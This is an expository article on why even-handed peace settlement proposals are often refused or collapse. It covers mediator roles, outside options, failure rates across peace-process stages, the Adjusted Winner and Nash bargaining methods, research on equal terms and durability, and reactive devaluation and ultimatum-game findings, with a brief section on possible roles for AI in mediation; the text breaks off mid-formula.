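# Why fair settlement proposals fail, and how AI mediators should be judged

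## Mediators, settlement proposals and the stages of a peace process

Mediation is one of the main ways outsiders help adversaries end a war, or another serious dispute, without a victory for either side. A third party talks to the adversaries, with their consent, and looks for terms they can all accept. A settlement proposal is any set of terms offered to the parties for this purpose. It may come from one of the parties, the mediator or, in recent experiments, a machine.

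Warring parties often refuse terms that look even-handed to outsiders, such as dividing the ministries, merging the armies and holding elections, or they sign them and go back to fighting. China's Communists and Nationalists signed an agreement on a coalition government and a single army in early 1946, and were at war again within a year. Uganda's government signed a power-sharing deal with the guerrillas of the National Resistance Army in December 1985, which also collapsed within a year. The political scientist Barbara Walter collected such cases in *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (1997) and asked why people walk away from a compromise when war is so destructive.

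### What a mediator does

The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) treats mediation as voluntary throughout. The parties can reject a mediator, and they can withdraw their consent after giving it. A mediator's terms bind the parties only once they accept them, whereas in arbitration they commit in advance to accept the verdict.

*International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985) draws on eight case studies, ranging from Soviet diplomacy between India and Pakistan to the work of the Red Cross, to distinguish three roles that a mediator can play. As a communicator, the mediator passes messages, which matters most when neither side dares to contact the other or when a side would look weak if it voiced a concession directly. As a formulator, the mediator finds or drafts terms that the parties, tied to their public positions, cannot think of or propose. In the talks over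 Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), for example, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, conveyed the idea that a deal could combine the constitution demanded by the white minority's party with the free election demanded by the African nationalists. As a manipulator, the mediator applies pressure with its own resources, such as aid, arms or votes at the United Nations. The American secretary of state Henry Kissinger, for example, offered economic aid to Rhodesia's white settlers.

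Mediators do less drafting than the word "proposal" may suggest. According to the United Nations, they usually have considerable freedom over procedure, but their freedom to make substantive proposals varies from case to case. Kane, who has worked on several mediation processes, writes in *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (2019) that mediators usually bring options from comparable conflicts or suggest ways to bridge two positions, and only occasionally write the text.

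Practitioners and scholars disagree about how neutral a mediator has to be. The United Nations calls impartiality a cornerstone of mediation. Zartman and Touval argued that parties care much more about whether the mediator can produce an outcome they like than about impartiality. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation in 1966 although Moscow was close to India, partly because that closeness might help Moscow persuade India to agree. However, Zartman and Touval worked mainly from mediations that succeeded, so their cases show that a biased mediator can succeed but provide little evidence of how often bias ruins the talks.

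### The outside option

A party's outside option is what it expects to get without a deal, and it refuses any offer it values less. An equal division can fail for this reason. Suppose that a government and a rebel movement are fighting over something worth 100 to whoever ends up with all of it, and that each would lose 10 by fighting on, whatever the outcome. Both believe that the government has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Fighting on is then worth 60 to the government (70 minus 10) and 20 to the rebels (30 minus 10). If a mediator proposes an equal split, the government refuses because it would get only 50. Any division that gives the government between 60 and 80 leaves both sides at least as well off as war, though few outsiders would call it even-handed.

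Each side's outside option is what it expects to get from fighting, and the two sides' expectations can be incompatible. If the rebels put their own chance of winning at 60 per cent, they will want at least 50 of the 100 being divided. The government still wants at least 60, so no division can satisfy both.

A mediator who only carries messages and drafts terms can change what the parties believe, or find a division of the stakes that they had missed. A mediator who applies pressure changes the payoffs, either by offering aid that makes the deal worth more or by threatening to shift support, which makes fighting worth less. Zartman and Touval noted the awkward consequence that a mediator may have to strengthen one side for a while, so that neither can hope to win and both still need a way out.

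Walter found that negotiations to end civil wars succeed less often than those in labour disputes or lawsuits, although by this logic the parties should be unusually keen to settle, because their alternative is more killing rather than a strike or a trial. Negotiations between American unions and employers end in a settlement 85 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of civil lawsuits settle out of court, but serious negotiations in civil wars led to a lasting settlement only 47 per cent of the time. The outcome must therefore depend on something besides the immediate value of the terms, and much of it happens after the signing.

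### Five stages at which a proposal can fail

Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, divides the resolution of civil wars into three steps, and the United Nations advises mediators to plan separately for pre-negotiation, negotiation and implementation. A somewhat finer division is useful here because the decision-makers and the meaning of "success" change from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Who decides | What counts as success |
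|---|---|---|
| Talks open | Leaders of the main parties | The parties meet and discuss what they are fighting about |
| Leaders sign | Leaders and their negotiators | Acceptance: an actual yes to specific terms at a specific time |
| Constituents ratify | Voters, legislators, party members, fighters | The people whom the leaders speak for approve the terms |
| Terms are carried out | Governments, commanders, officials | Troops disarm, prisoners go free, elections take place |
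| Peace lasts | Anyone able to restart the war | Durability: no return to violence, often over five years |

Walter's list of 29 large civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1992 gives rough odds for several of these stages. In 12 of the wars, the parties never held serious talks, meaning face-to-face meetings on the substance of the war that were, as far as she could judge, in good faith. Of the 17 wars that reached serious talks, 13 produced a signed political settlement, not just a ceasefire. Eight of those settlements held for at least five years. The process therefore failed most often before there were any terms to judge, and it failed more often after a signature (five wars) than between the start of talks and a signature (four). These numbers are small and depend on one scholar's coding, but they suggest that finding terms both sides can sign is not the hardest part.

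Walter's table leaves out ratification, which may be a formal vote or simply whether the fighters follow their leaders. The United Nations warns mediators not to assume that the conflict parties represent the wider public, and notes that armed groups may splinter during talks. Constituents can also turn against a deal later. Colombia's government signed a peace accord with the FARC guerrillas in 2016, and two years later Iván Duque won the presidency by rallying voters against it. He did not abandon the accord. The peace researcher Madhav Joshi, whose work Stowe describes in *International partners boost peace agreement success, Notre Dame study finds*, credits the many foreign governments and organisations that were helping to carry it out, because their involvement meant that walking away would do more damage to Duque's reputation.

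Peace processes often fail when the parties have to carry out the terms. The fullest early count, Stina Högbladh's *Peace Agreements 1975-2011*, found that the parties never implemented 77 of 216 agreements. It draws on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group that records armed conflicts worldwide, where Högbladh was a researcher. The same parties avoided renewed violence in only 19 of those 77 cases, or a quarter, which is far below the rate for agreements as a whole. The causation can run either way, because broken promises may restart a war and renewed fighting prevents the parties from keeping their promises. Partial implementation can also be risky. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, reports that uneven implementation of the Colombian accord helped dissident and other armed groups to expand and fragment.

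A peace process can succeed at one stage and fail at another. Mexico's government and the Zapatista rebels signed the San Andrés Accords in 1996. Nobody implemented them, but the armed conflict never restarted. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the government and a rebel group called the CNDP made peace on 23 March 2009. The fighting between them stopped at once, and about 5,300 rebel soldiers joined the national army. In 2012 a new group, M23, made up mostly of former CNDP rebels, mutinied and captured the city of Goma. It complained that the government had not respected the agreement. Högbladh points out that the Uppsala data treat M23 as a new party, so they do not count its rebellion as renewed violence between the original signatories.

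### How often agreements are reached, and how often they last

Of the 216 agreements Högbladh counts, 125 (58 per cent) ended violence between the signatories for at least five years. Her definition covers agreements that settle the whole dispute, settle part of it, or only lay out a process for settling it later.

The average also combines agreements signed during active conflict with those signed after the fighting had stopped or fallen to a low level. Of the 75 agreements in the second group, only 15 were followed by a relapse within five years. Of the other 141, about 65 held, or 46 per cent, which is probably the better guide for a mediator working in the middle of a war. Violence also returned more often in conflicts over who governs (after 66 of 156 agreements) than in conflicts over territory (after 12 of 47).

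Walter reports in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that 55 per cent of wars between states ended by negotiation from 1940 to 1990, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars. She argues that civil wars are harder to settle because the sides cannot trust each other to keep the terms once they have disarmed.

Even these figures depend on which wars are counted. In her policy paper of the same year, Walter gives 60 and 29 per cent. The policy paper runs to 1992 but leaves out smaller conflicts, so it covers 29 civil wars, while the article covers 41. Twenty per cent of 41 is about eight successful settlements, and the policy paper also has eight. The two lists therefore seem to differ much more in the number of failures than in the number of successes.

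Newer counts of how many agreements last are close to Högbladh's. Stowe, writing for the University of Notre Dame, reports that nearly four in ten peace agreements of the past 50 years failed within five years of signing, though the announcement does not explain the count. The failure rate is lower when only comprehensive agreements are counted. Quinn and Sharif (2022), in *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories*, found that three out of four of these kept the peace among those who signed. Westendorf (2015), in *Why Peace Processes Fail*, found a similar difference in the Uppsala data for an earlier period. About 45 per cent of all agreements failed within five years, but violence restarted after only 30 per cent of final agreements. The failure rate is higher when wars are counted instead of agreements. Palik (2025), in *Costly Concessions*, cites research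 showing that half of all civil wars recur within five years, however they ended.

A five-year test also counts many failed settlements of territorial conflicts as successes. According to Quinn and Sharif, when fighting resumes in these conflicts, it most often does so more than five years after the signing. When fighting over control of the central government resumes, it most often does so in the first year. Most of these studies also measure only whether the war resumed, but Westendorf describes many post-war societies as stuck in "neither war, nor peace", and gives the example of El Salvador, where criminal violence tripled just after the settlement.

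The share of conflicts that ended through a peace agreement fell from 23 per cent in the 1970s to 4 per cent in the 2010s, according to Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2025*. The share that ended in decisive victory also fell, from 49 to 9 per cent, so most of the recent conflicts have either ended in some other way or continued. Pettersson, Högbladh and Öberg's *Organized violence, 1989–2018 and peace agreements* counts 23 agreements from 2015 to 2018, of which only Colombia's ended a conflict. This is partly because fewer of the recent signatories were still fighting when they signed.

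None of these counts measures how fair the terms were. They show that agreements of every kind often fail, but we can't use them to determine whether fair agreements fail more or less often than lopsided ones.

### Where AI comes in

AI systems can take part in a dispute in four capacities, and a score that suits one may be meaningless for another:

- An adviser helps one side to prepare its case and weigh the offers it receives.
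- An AI mediator serves all the parties, by steering the talks or proposing terms.
- A deliberation assistant gathers a group's opinions and drafts statements that its members may endorse, in a rating or vote that binds nobody.
- A delegate bargains on a person's behalf, sometimes with authority to close the deal.

Many people who work in peace mediation have a more modest role for AI in mind. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. It recommends AI tools for jobs such as translation, scenario planning and monitoring after a deal, with a human mediator in control of all of them.

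## Fairness on paper and why a fair division can be refused

A division is fair on paper if anyone can compute that it is fair from the proposal's terms and the parties' stated preferences. Mathematicians and economists have written definitions of this fairness that a computer can check, and have devised procedures that always produce terms that meet them. But most of these definitions leave out what each side could get without a settlement, so a side can have good reason to refuse a division that meets every definition.

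### Efficiency, envy-freeness and equitability

Suppose two sides, A and B, disagree about four issues. Each side divides 100 points among the issues to show how much it cares about getting its way on each one.

| Issue | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 40 | 20 |
| Security posts | 30 | 25 |
| Revenue | 20 | 45 |
| Prisoners | 10 | 10 |

One compromise is to split every issue down the middle, which gives each side 50 of its own points. This division is envy-free, meaning neither side would prefer the other's share. It is also equitable, which in this field means that both sides get the same number of points, with each side scoring by its own preferences.

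But splitting every issue in half is inefficient. A division is efficient (or Pareto optimal) if no other division would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Here, A cares twice as much about territory as B does, and B cares more than twice as much about revenue as A does, so both gain if they trade. If A takes territory and the security posts while B takes revenue and gets its way on prisoners, A has 70 points and B has 55.

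The 70/55 division is efficient but not equitable. It is still envy-free, because B values A's share at only 45 points. When two sides have 100 points each, a division of everything at stake is envy-free if both get at least 50 (Brams and Togman, *Camp David*, 1996).

None of these three tests takes account of either side's outside option.

### Adjusted Winner, step by step

The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised a procedure, Adjusted Winner, whose results are efficient, envy-free and equitable all at once. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* sets out the steps, which work as follows in the four-issue example:

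1. Each side distributes its 100 points in secret.
2. Each issue goes to the side that put more points on it. A gets territory and the security posts (70 points) and B gets revenue (45).
3. A tied issue goes to the side that is behind. B therefore gets its way on prisoners, which brings it to 55.
4. The side that is ahead hands over issues, or parts of them, until the totals are equal. It begins with the issue on which its own points are lowest relative to the other side's. For A this is security (30/25, or 1.2) rather than territory (40/20, or 2), because giving up security costs A less for every point that B gains.

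If *p* is the fraction of the security posts that A hands over, the two sides' totals are equal when 70 − 30*p* = 55 + 25*p*, so *p* is 15/55, or 27.3 per cent. Each side then gets 61.8 points, compared with 50 if everything were halved.

*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) proves that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that is always efficient and equitable while splitting at most one issue. It also shows that no other division would leave the side with fewer points with more than it gets under Adjusted Winner. These results support a respectable argument that 61.8 points each is the fairest possible deal.

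### Camp David and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict

No warring parties are known to have settled a conflict with Adjusted Winner. Scholars have instead estimated the points each side would have assigned and worked out what the procedure would have produced. Brams and Togman did this for the agreement that Egypt and Israel reached at Camp David in 1978, and Aziz and colleagues report that the actual agreement was very close to the computed one. The match is weak evidence that the procedure can predict or produce agreements, because Brams and Togman already knew how the talks had ended when they estimated the points.

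The Israeli-Palestinian conflict is a harder test because there was no final settlement to compare the result with. Massoud (2000), in *Fair Division, Adjusted Winner Procedure (AW), and the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*, used an original survey to estimate how much each side cared about nine issues. Under the procedure, Israel won on security, East Jerusalem, water and the normalisation of relations. The Palestinians won on sovereignty, refugees, and the Israeli settlements in the West Bank and in Gaza. The two sides had to compromise on borders.

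The result changed when Massoud treated security and borders as a single issue, even though neither side's preferences had changed. East Jerusalem, which had gone to Israel, became the issue that the two sides had to share. The same thing happens in the four-issue example if A and B treat territory and security posts as one issue, worth 70 points to A and 45 to B. B then gets 13 per cent of both instead of 27 per cent of the posts alone, and each side ends up with 60.9 points. Whoever draws up the list of issues therefore has some power over the outcome, even if a computer calculates the division.

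Each side could also plausibly reject Massoud's division. The procedure represents the importance of each issue only as a number of points, so it can't distinguish between an issue a party would like to win and one its leaders could not survive losing.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash published a solution to the bargaining problem that takes outside options into account. Let *u*A and *u*B be the value of a deal to each side, and *d*A and *d*B the value of having no deal. Among the deals that leave neither side worse off than no deal, Nash's solution is the one with the largest value of

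(*u*A − *d*A) × (*u*B − *d*B)

Each bracket is what one side gains by signing. If either side gains nothing, the product is zero, so the formula favours deals from which both sides gain.

Nash proved that this formula is the only rule that meets four conditions. The result must be efficient, and two sides in identical positions must get the same. Rescaling one side's points (say, from 100 to 1,000) must make no difference. The result must also stay the same if some of the unchosen options become unavailable.

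Because of the rescaling condition, Nash's solution never requires anyone to compare A's points with B's. Adjusted Winner does, because it treats 61.8 of A's points as equal to 61.8 of B's, even if the dispute is about survival for one side and money for the other.

Suppose first that having no deal is worth nothing to either side. Nash's solution then gives A 68 points and B 56.7, with only one-fifteenth of the security posts going to B. The product of the two scores is about 3,853, compared with 3,821 for the equal deal. For every 1 per cent of the posts that A hands over, A loses 0.3 points and B gains 0.25. The transfer stops at the point where handing over slightly more would lower A's score by the same percentage as it raised B's. Two reputable standards of fairness therefore lead to different terms even when neither side has an alternative to a deal.

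Now suppose A expects the equivalent of 65 points from fighting on, and B expects 40. A refuses the equal deal because 61.8 is less than 65. Both sides would accept the lopsided 70/55 division, which leaves A 5 points and B 15 points better off than no deal. Nash's solution is now 75 points for A and 50 for B, with A getting all the territory, all the security posts and half of what it wants on prisoners.

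| Deal | A | B | Does A sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every issue split in half | 50 | 50 | No |
| Adjusted Winner | 61.8 | 61.8 | No |
| Nash, no deal worth 0 to both | 68 | 56.7 | Yes |
| No issue split | 70 | 55 | Yes |
| Nash, no deal worth 65 and 40 | 75 | 50 | Yes |

B would accept any of the five deals in the table. All five are envy-free, and all except the first are efficient. A refuses only the two equitable deals.

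### Fairness or bargaining power

One argument for calling the 75/50 deal fair is that each side gains exactly 10 points compared with having no deal. On this view, cooperation produces only the gain over the two sides' outside options, and they share that gain equally. A would have had its first 65 points without a deal.

Under Nash's solution, a party can improve its share by arming itself or attacking the other side. If A buys more weapons and raises its outside option from 65 to 75, the solution moves to 80/45. If A instead shells B's towns until B's outside option falls from 40 to 30, the solution also moves to 80/45. In both cases A gains 5 points and B loses 5, although what each side wants hasn't changed. A standard that rewards a party for making the other's situation worse is hard to defend as a standard of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls denied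 that giving to each according to their "threat advantage" was a conception of justice at all.

At 80/45, the deal is no longer envy-free either, because B values A's share at 55 points. Once A's outside option exceeds 75, every envy-free division gives A less than it expects from fighting. A mediator then has to choose between envy-free terms and terms that A might sign.

Nash's solution is better understood as an estimate of what two sides of given strength could agree on. It is only as fair as the outside options it uses, which may reflect something most people would respect, such as a region's ability to govern itself, or something like a siege.

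Outside options limit what a mediator can achieve, but a mediator who accepts these limits does not have to accept Nash's way of dividing the gains. In the example, the efficient deals that both sides would accept run from 65/59.2 to 82.2/40. A mediator who cares about equality could propose 66/58.3, which leaves A slightly better off than fighting and is much closer to equal than 75/50. But A might hold out for more, knowing that B would still gain from much worse terms. The 65 that A expects from fighting is also only an estimate, and it may change during the war or the talks.

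### What the methods assume

Both methods depend on each side reporting its preferences honestly. Suppose A has found out exactly how B will distribute its points. A's true points are 40 for territory, 30 for security, 20 for revenue and 10 for prisoners, but it declares 21, 26, 43 and 10. It still wins territory and security, because it narrowly outbids B on both, but it now appears to have only 47 points to B's 55. B must therefore give up 40 per cent of the prisoners issue, which leaves each side with 51 points on paper. By its true preferences A has 74, compared with 61.8 if it had been honest.

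The trick can also backfire badly. If B actually puts 25 points on territory, 25 on security, 40 on revenue and 10 on prisoners, A's false declaration loses it the territory and leaves it with only 30 of its true points, when honesty would have given it 59. According to Pacific Standard, Brams's reply to the charge of manipulation is that lying helps only a side that knows precisely how the other will distribute its points. This is less reassuring in a war than in a divorce, because both sides in a war employ spies. Aziz and colleagues show that an honest side always gets at least half of its points, whatever the other side declares. But they also confirm that the procedure guarantees equal and efficient results only as measured by the declared preferences.

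The next assumption is that the parties can divide what they are fighting about. In the example, B should get 27.3 per cent of the security posts. If there are eleven equally useful posts, B gets three. If there is a single hilltop fort, the number has no obvious meaning. In one of NYU's own examples, one person ends up owning 99 per cent of an item and the other 1 per cent. Bredereck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusted Winner*, acknowledge that splitting items causes practical complications and propose selling some of them and sharing the proceeds. That could work for a couple's summer cottage, but few governments would sell a fort or a holy site.

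Adding up points also assumes that the value of one issue does not depend on who wins another, which is rarely true in peace settlements. For example, sovereignty over a region is worth less to a party if the other side's army controls the roads into it.

The calculation also needs a single set of preferences for each side. A government, its generals and its voters may rank the issues differently, and there is no neutral way to combine their rankings into one allocation of 100 points. If A's generals care mainly about the security posts, they may reject a deal that gives up three of them, even if the president likes it overall.

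Finally, the points measure what the parties would get if everyone carried out the terms. A promise scored at 70 points is worth less than that to a party that doubts the other side will keep it.

### Evidence that equal terms last longer

Fair terms may still be useful. The best evidence for them comes from a series of studies by Daniel Druckman, Cecilia Albin and Lynn Wagner, who asked whether peace agreements with just terms last longer.

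Their definition of justice is broader than the mathematical one. Scholars of international relations usually mean equality when they discuss fairness, according to *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020), which argues that this is only one of its two faces. Druckman and Albin, in *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements* (2011), looked for four principles in the texts of agreements:

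- Equality: the parties receive the same treatment, or equal shares of resources or burdens.
- Proportionality: shares follow some relevant difference, such as the size of each group.
- Compensation: a party is repaid for losses or past wrongs.
- Need: resources go to those who lack basics such as food or housing.

The sample was 16 agreements to end civil wars, from Zimbabwe's at the start of the 1980s to Sierra Leone's in 1996. Two coders independently judged how central each principle was to an agreement's main terms, from 0 (absent) to 2 (central), so the overall justice score could reach 8. Their scores matched closely, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The average justice score was 2.9, and the highest was Mozambique's 4.5.

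Druckman and Albin measured success on a three-step scale (failure, partial success, success) from earlier work by George Downs and Stephen Stedman. They described their subject as durability over five years, but according to Wagner and Druckman's *Drivers of Durable Peace* (2016), the scale measures only the first two years after an agreement.

The overall justice score correlated with success at 0.56. Almost all of this came from equality, which alone correlated at 0.76. The other principles correlated at between 0.10 and 0.16, close to zero. In the data that Wagner and Druckman later published for the same cases, all six successful agreements scored at least 1.33 out of 2 on equality, and all six failures scored 1.33 or lower.

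Some conflicts are harder to end than others, so Druckman and Albin also used an index of difficulty. It counts obstacles such as hostile neighbours, large armies, and diamonds or other resources that can fund a war. Difficulty correlated more strongly with success (−0.65) than the overall justice score did. Controlling for difficulty reduced the correlation between justice and success from 0.56 to 0.46, which is only weakly significant with so few cases. The correlation between equality and success was still 0.63 with the same control.

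Two decisions about the data strengthened the correlation between overall justice and success. Druckman and Albin left out Rwanda because outsiders had coerced its government into signing the 1993 agreement, which scored high on justice but collapsed into genocide the next year. They also downgraded El Salvador, which had a below-average justice score, from success to partial success because crime and poverty had grown worse. Both decisions are defensible, but with all 16 cases and the original scores, Wagner and Druckman report a correlation of only 0.40, which is not statistically significant. The correlation between equality and success barely changes, at 0.73, so the finding about equality is much more robust than the one about justice in general.

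In Rwanda, mediators and observers pushed government hardliners to accept a 50-50 split in the command of the new army. The split looked even, but the hardliners saw it as a loss that others had forced on them.

Albin and Druckman (2012), in *Equality Matters*, compared different forms of equality. Equal treatment (the same rights and opportunities for all groups) and equal shares (for example, of political power) were associated with durable agreements. Equal military measures, such as matching steps to disarm, did not show the same association. Negotiations with fair procedures, in which the parties had a proper say and nobody imposed the terms, more often led to equal terms. Equality accounted for the link between fair procedures and durability whether or not the parties were similar in power. This finding is the best answer to the claim that equal terms last only when the two sides are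 equally strong.

The evidence linking equality to a broader peace is weaker. Wagner and Druckman followed the same 16 cases for eight years and scored them on reconciliation and on the state of their security and governing institutions. The correlation between equality and these scores was 0.45, which is not statistically significant with so few cases. Their analysis suggests that equality helps indirectly, by stabilising the agreement in the early years so that reconciliation and reform can follow.

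Druckman and Wagner (2019), in *Justice Matters*, strengthen the argument with a larger study of 50 agreements from 1957 to 2008. They found a path from fair procedures to just terms, then to stable agreements and lasting peace. In this sample, justice had a stronger effect on lasting peace than the features of the conflict they included.

### Cause and effect

The studies can't establish that equal terms cause peace to last. Nobody assigns peace terms at random, and parties that are tired of fighting, or that already trust each other a little, may be more willing to agree to equal terms and keep them. In that case, equal terms are a sign that the parties are serious, and a mediator who inserts them into a deal between less willing parties may gain nothing. Controlling for difficulty deals with part of this problem, but the difficulty index covers factors such as armies and neighbours, not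 how much the leaders wanted peace.

Druckman and Albin also compared pairs of conflicts that were about equally difficult, asking students to score the agreements and what happened afterwards. Bosnia's agreement had more justice than Cambodia's and lasted better, as the theory predicts. Guatemala's had more than El Salvador's, but the students rated it as less durable. Druckman and Albin argued that Guatemala's terms dealt with past wrongs without addressing the causes of the war, and that El Salvador's agreement had done worse than the students thought. This explanation may be right, but they offered it after seeing the result.

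Careful drafting is a possible alternative explanation. *Intrastate peace agreements and the durability of peace*, a 2013 study of peace after civil conflicts between 1946 and 2010, found that the design quality of the agreement had a significant effect on how long peace lasted. The best agreements dealt with all the obstacles to cooperation. Negotiators who are that thorough may well include equal rights and shared offices too, in which case some of the apparent effect of equality would be due to careful drafting.

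The coders in these studies measured how central equality was to the text of an agreement, whereas the formal tests of fairness measure how satisfied each side is with its share. A deal that gives A 75 points and B 50 would still score well on equality if it guaranteed equal rights for both populations and equal seats on a joint commission. The studies therefore support writing equal treatment into an agreement much more than they support equalising the parties' points. Because the samples included only signed agreements, the results don't show whether a fair proposal is more likely to be accepted.

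## How people judge an offer: source, intention and sacred values

People judge an offer by its terms, but also by who made it, what else that person could have offered, and whether accepting it would mean trading away something they hold sacred. Psychologists and economists have studied these reactions by presenting the same terms in different ways.

### Reactive devaluation

Reactive devaluation means thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it. Korobkin (2006), in *Psychological Impediments to Mediation Success*, describes a 1980s experiment in which American students rated an arms control proposal lower if they believed it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, than if they believed it came from President Ronald Reagan.

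Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, ran three studies of the same tendency in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They began with a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Israeli Jews rated it less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the Israeli government.

In the second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed the other side had written it. The researchers also attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was dovish at the time. Arabs and Jewish hawks saw the proposal as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. The hawks reacted to their own government much as they might to an enemy, so a leader who signs a deal may find that domestic opponents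 devalue it because of its source.

In the third study, Maoz's team looked at how people interpret a plan's terms. Peace plans contain many phrases with more than one possible meaning. A reader may take "security arrangements" to mean joint patrols when their own side wrote the plan, but foreign soldiers at a checkpoint when the other side did. If so, two people who attribute the same text to different sides are in effect judging different deals.

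Grant, Shahwan and colleagues found that a Palestinian delegate's accent affected how Jewish Israelis judged the benefits of a trust-building proposal. Participants heard the delegate's proposal in Hebrew with either a stronger or a weaker Arabic accent.

### Bias or reasonable inference

Thinking less of an enemy's offer can be sensible, because the enemy may know something about the terms that the recipient doesn't. Suppose a plan would be worth either 60 or 40 points to side B, depending on how much water lies under a strip of territory, and B considers the two equally likely. The plan's expected value to B is 50, more than the 45 it would get without a deal. Now suppose side A has surveyed the land. A would always offer these terms if they were worth only 40 to B, but would offer them one time in four if they were worth 60. Once A makes the offer, B should lower its estimate of the chance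 that the plan is worth 60 from 50 to 20 per cent. The expected value falls to 44, so B should refuse. If a mediator who knew no more than B had proposed the same terms, their expected value would still be 50.

Korobkin calls this the fear of private information, and it could explain both the arms control result and the Israeli ones. Few students know much about missile limits, so learning that a proposal came from the Soviets gave them useful evidence about whether it was good for the United States. An experiment that changes only the author's name can't separate this kind of inference from prejudice.

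People may also devalue an offer for other reasons. The recipient may dislike the other side so much that denying it something it wants is a benefit in itself. Or the recipient may take the offer as a sign that the other side is willing to concede more, and so hold out for better terms, which is risky but not necessarily irrational.

The best evidence that people also devalue offers for no good reason comes from a scenario without an adversary. Students imagined that they had done unpaid research for a professor, who might reward them with either $900 or credit as a co-author. Those who then learned that the professor was offering one of these rewards rated the other as more valuable. The students could not learn from the professor's choice how much either reward was worth to them, and nothing in the scenario suggested that they could bargain for more.

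It is less clear how much of this carries over to a real peace plan. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, asked 450 Israelis by telephone about the Geneva Accords, a two-state plan that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated in 2003. Each person first heard what polls supposedly showed about support for the plan on each side. News about Palestinian opinion made almost no difference. After hearing that most Palestinians supported the plan, 48 per cent said they would vote for it, compared with 52 per cent after hearing that most opposed it. This suggests that respondents did not assume that whatever pleases Palestinians must be bad for Israel. News about other Israelis mattered more, with support at 57 per cent when most Israelis were said to be in favour and 39 per cent when most were said to be against.

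Participants were also somewhat more willing to vote for the plan when opinion on the two sides matched (55 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when it didn't), although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They seem to have reasoned that a deal only one side likes is unlikely to be carried out. Among participants told that most Israelis opposed the plan, 52 per cent would vote for it if they were told that most Palestinians opposed it too, but only 36 per cent if they were told that most Palestinians supported it.

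Malhotra and Ginges varied who supported the plan but not who wrote it, so their result does not directly challenge the findings of Maoz and colleagues. Their participants also only partly believed the polls. On a seven-point scale, agreement that most Palestinians supported the accords was 3.5 among those told that they did and 3.0 among those told the opposite. The study does show that people think about an adversary's view of a deal in more than one way. The adversary's approval can be a warning about the terms, but it is also a reason to expect the adversary to keep them.

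An adversary can even be a more effective messenger than an outside expert. According to *Hope for peace may be encouraged by enemies in Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (2016), messages of hope from Palestinians made Jewish Israelis more hopeful, even when the speaker was a former militia member who had attacked Israeli military targets. Similar messages from outside experts had no effect. The Palestinians' messages contained no terms that anyone could suspect of being a trap, which may be why they worked.

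### Terms proposed by a mediator

When people object to the source of an offer, a mediator can propose the terms instead. Korobkin, a law professor who also mediates lawsuits, tested this with Chris Guthrie. Participants played injured people suing for damages and received a settlement proposal from either the defendant or a mediator. When the defendant had treated them badly during the lawsuit, they were less likely to accept the proposal from the defendant than from the mediator. When the defendant had been polite and respectful, they were no more likely to accept the mediator's proposal than the defendant's.

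The result suggests that attributing a proposal to a mediator removes spite, since accepting it no longer feels like giving a hated opponent what they want. Korobkin and Guthrie couldn't show that it also removes the fear that the opponent has private information. A mediator can try to reduce that fear by vouching for the terms, but this only helps if the parties think the mediator would have noticed a trap.

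Mediators can also ask each side, before any offer exists, which of several possible deals it would accept. Someone who has called a deal acceptable will find it awkward to reject it later. But the method can backfire. In Korobkin's example, a plaintiff who would settle for $50,000 tells the mediator that the minimum is $75,000, hoping to get more. The plaintiff may then become attached to the higher figure and refuse a $50,000 offer they would have accepted at the start.

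### The ultimatum game and the proposer's intentions

Economists use the ultimatum game to study how people respond to unfair offers. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses the split, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. In practice, proposers typically offer between 30 and 50 per cent, and responders often refuse offers below 20 per cent.

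Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders refuse the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. A dislike of unequal outcomes is one explanation for why people refuse offers, but it can't explain this difference, because the outcome is the same each time.

Hinz and Nicklisch (2015), in *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, tested the idea in a larger experiment with students in Hamburg. In every game the proposer could offer to keep 8 out of 10 and give the responder 2, but the alternative to this offer varied between games. The 427 responders decided in advance whether they would accept each possible offer.

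| The proposer's alternative to 8/2 | Responders who refused 8/2 |
|---|---|
| An equal split, 5/5 | 57% |
| A split that gave the responder more than the proposer (two games) | 48% and 49% |
| None (both options were 8/2) | 36% |
| A split that was worse for the responder | 32% |

More than a third of responders refused even when the proposer had no choice, so many people do dislike the inequality itself. When the proposer could have offered an equal split, 57 per cent refused. Responders were more forgiving when the proposer could have offered them more only by taking the smaller share.

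Falk and Fischbacher have also put this reaction into a formula. It treats an offer's unkindness as the gap between the two payoffs multiplied by an intention factor, which is 1 if the proposer could have been fairer without ending up behind, and lower if not. A responder who refuses an unkind offer gives up money but gets satisfaction from hurting the proposer. For the 8/2 split, in a simplified version of the model, this satisfaction is

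*s* × *f* × 6 × 8 = 48*sf*

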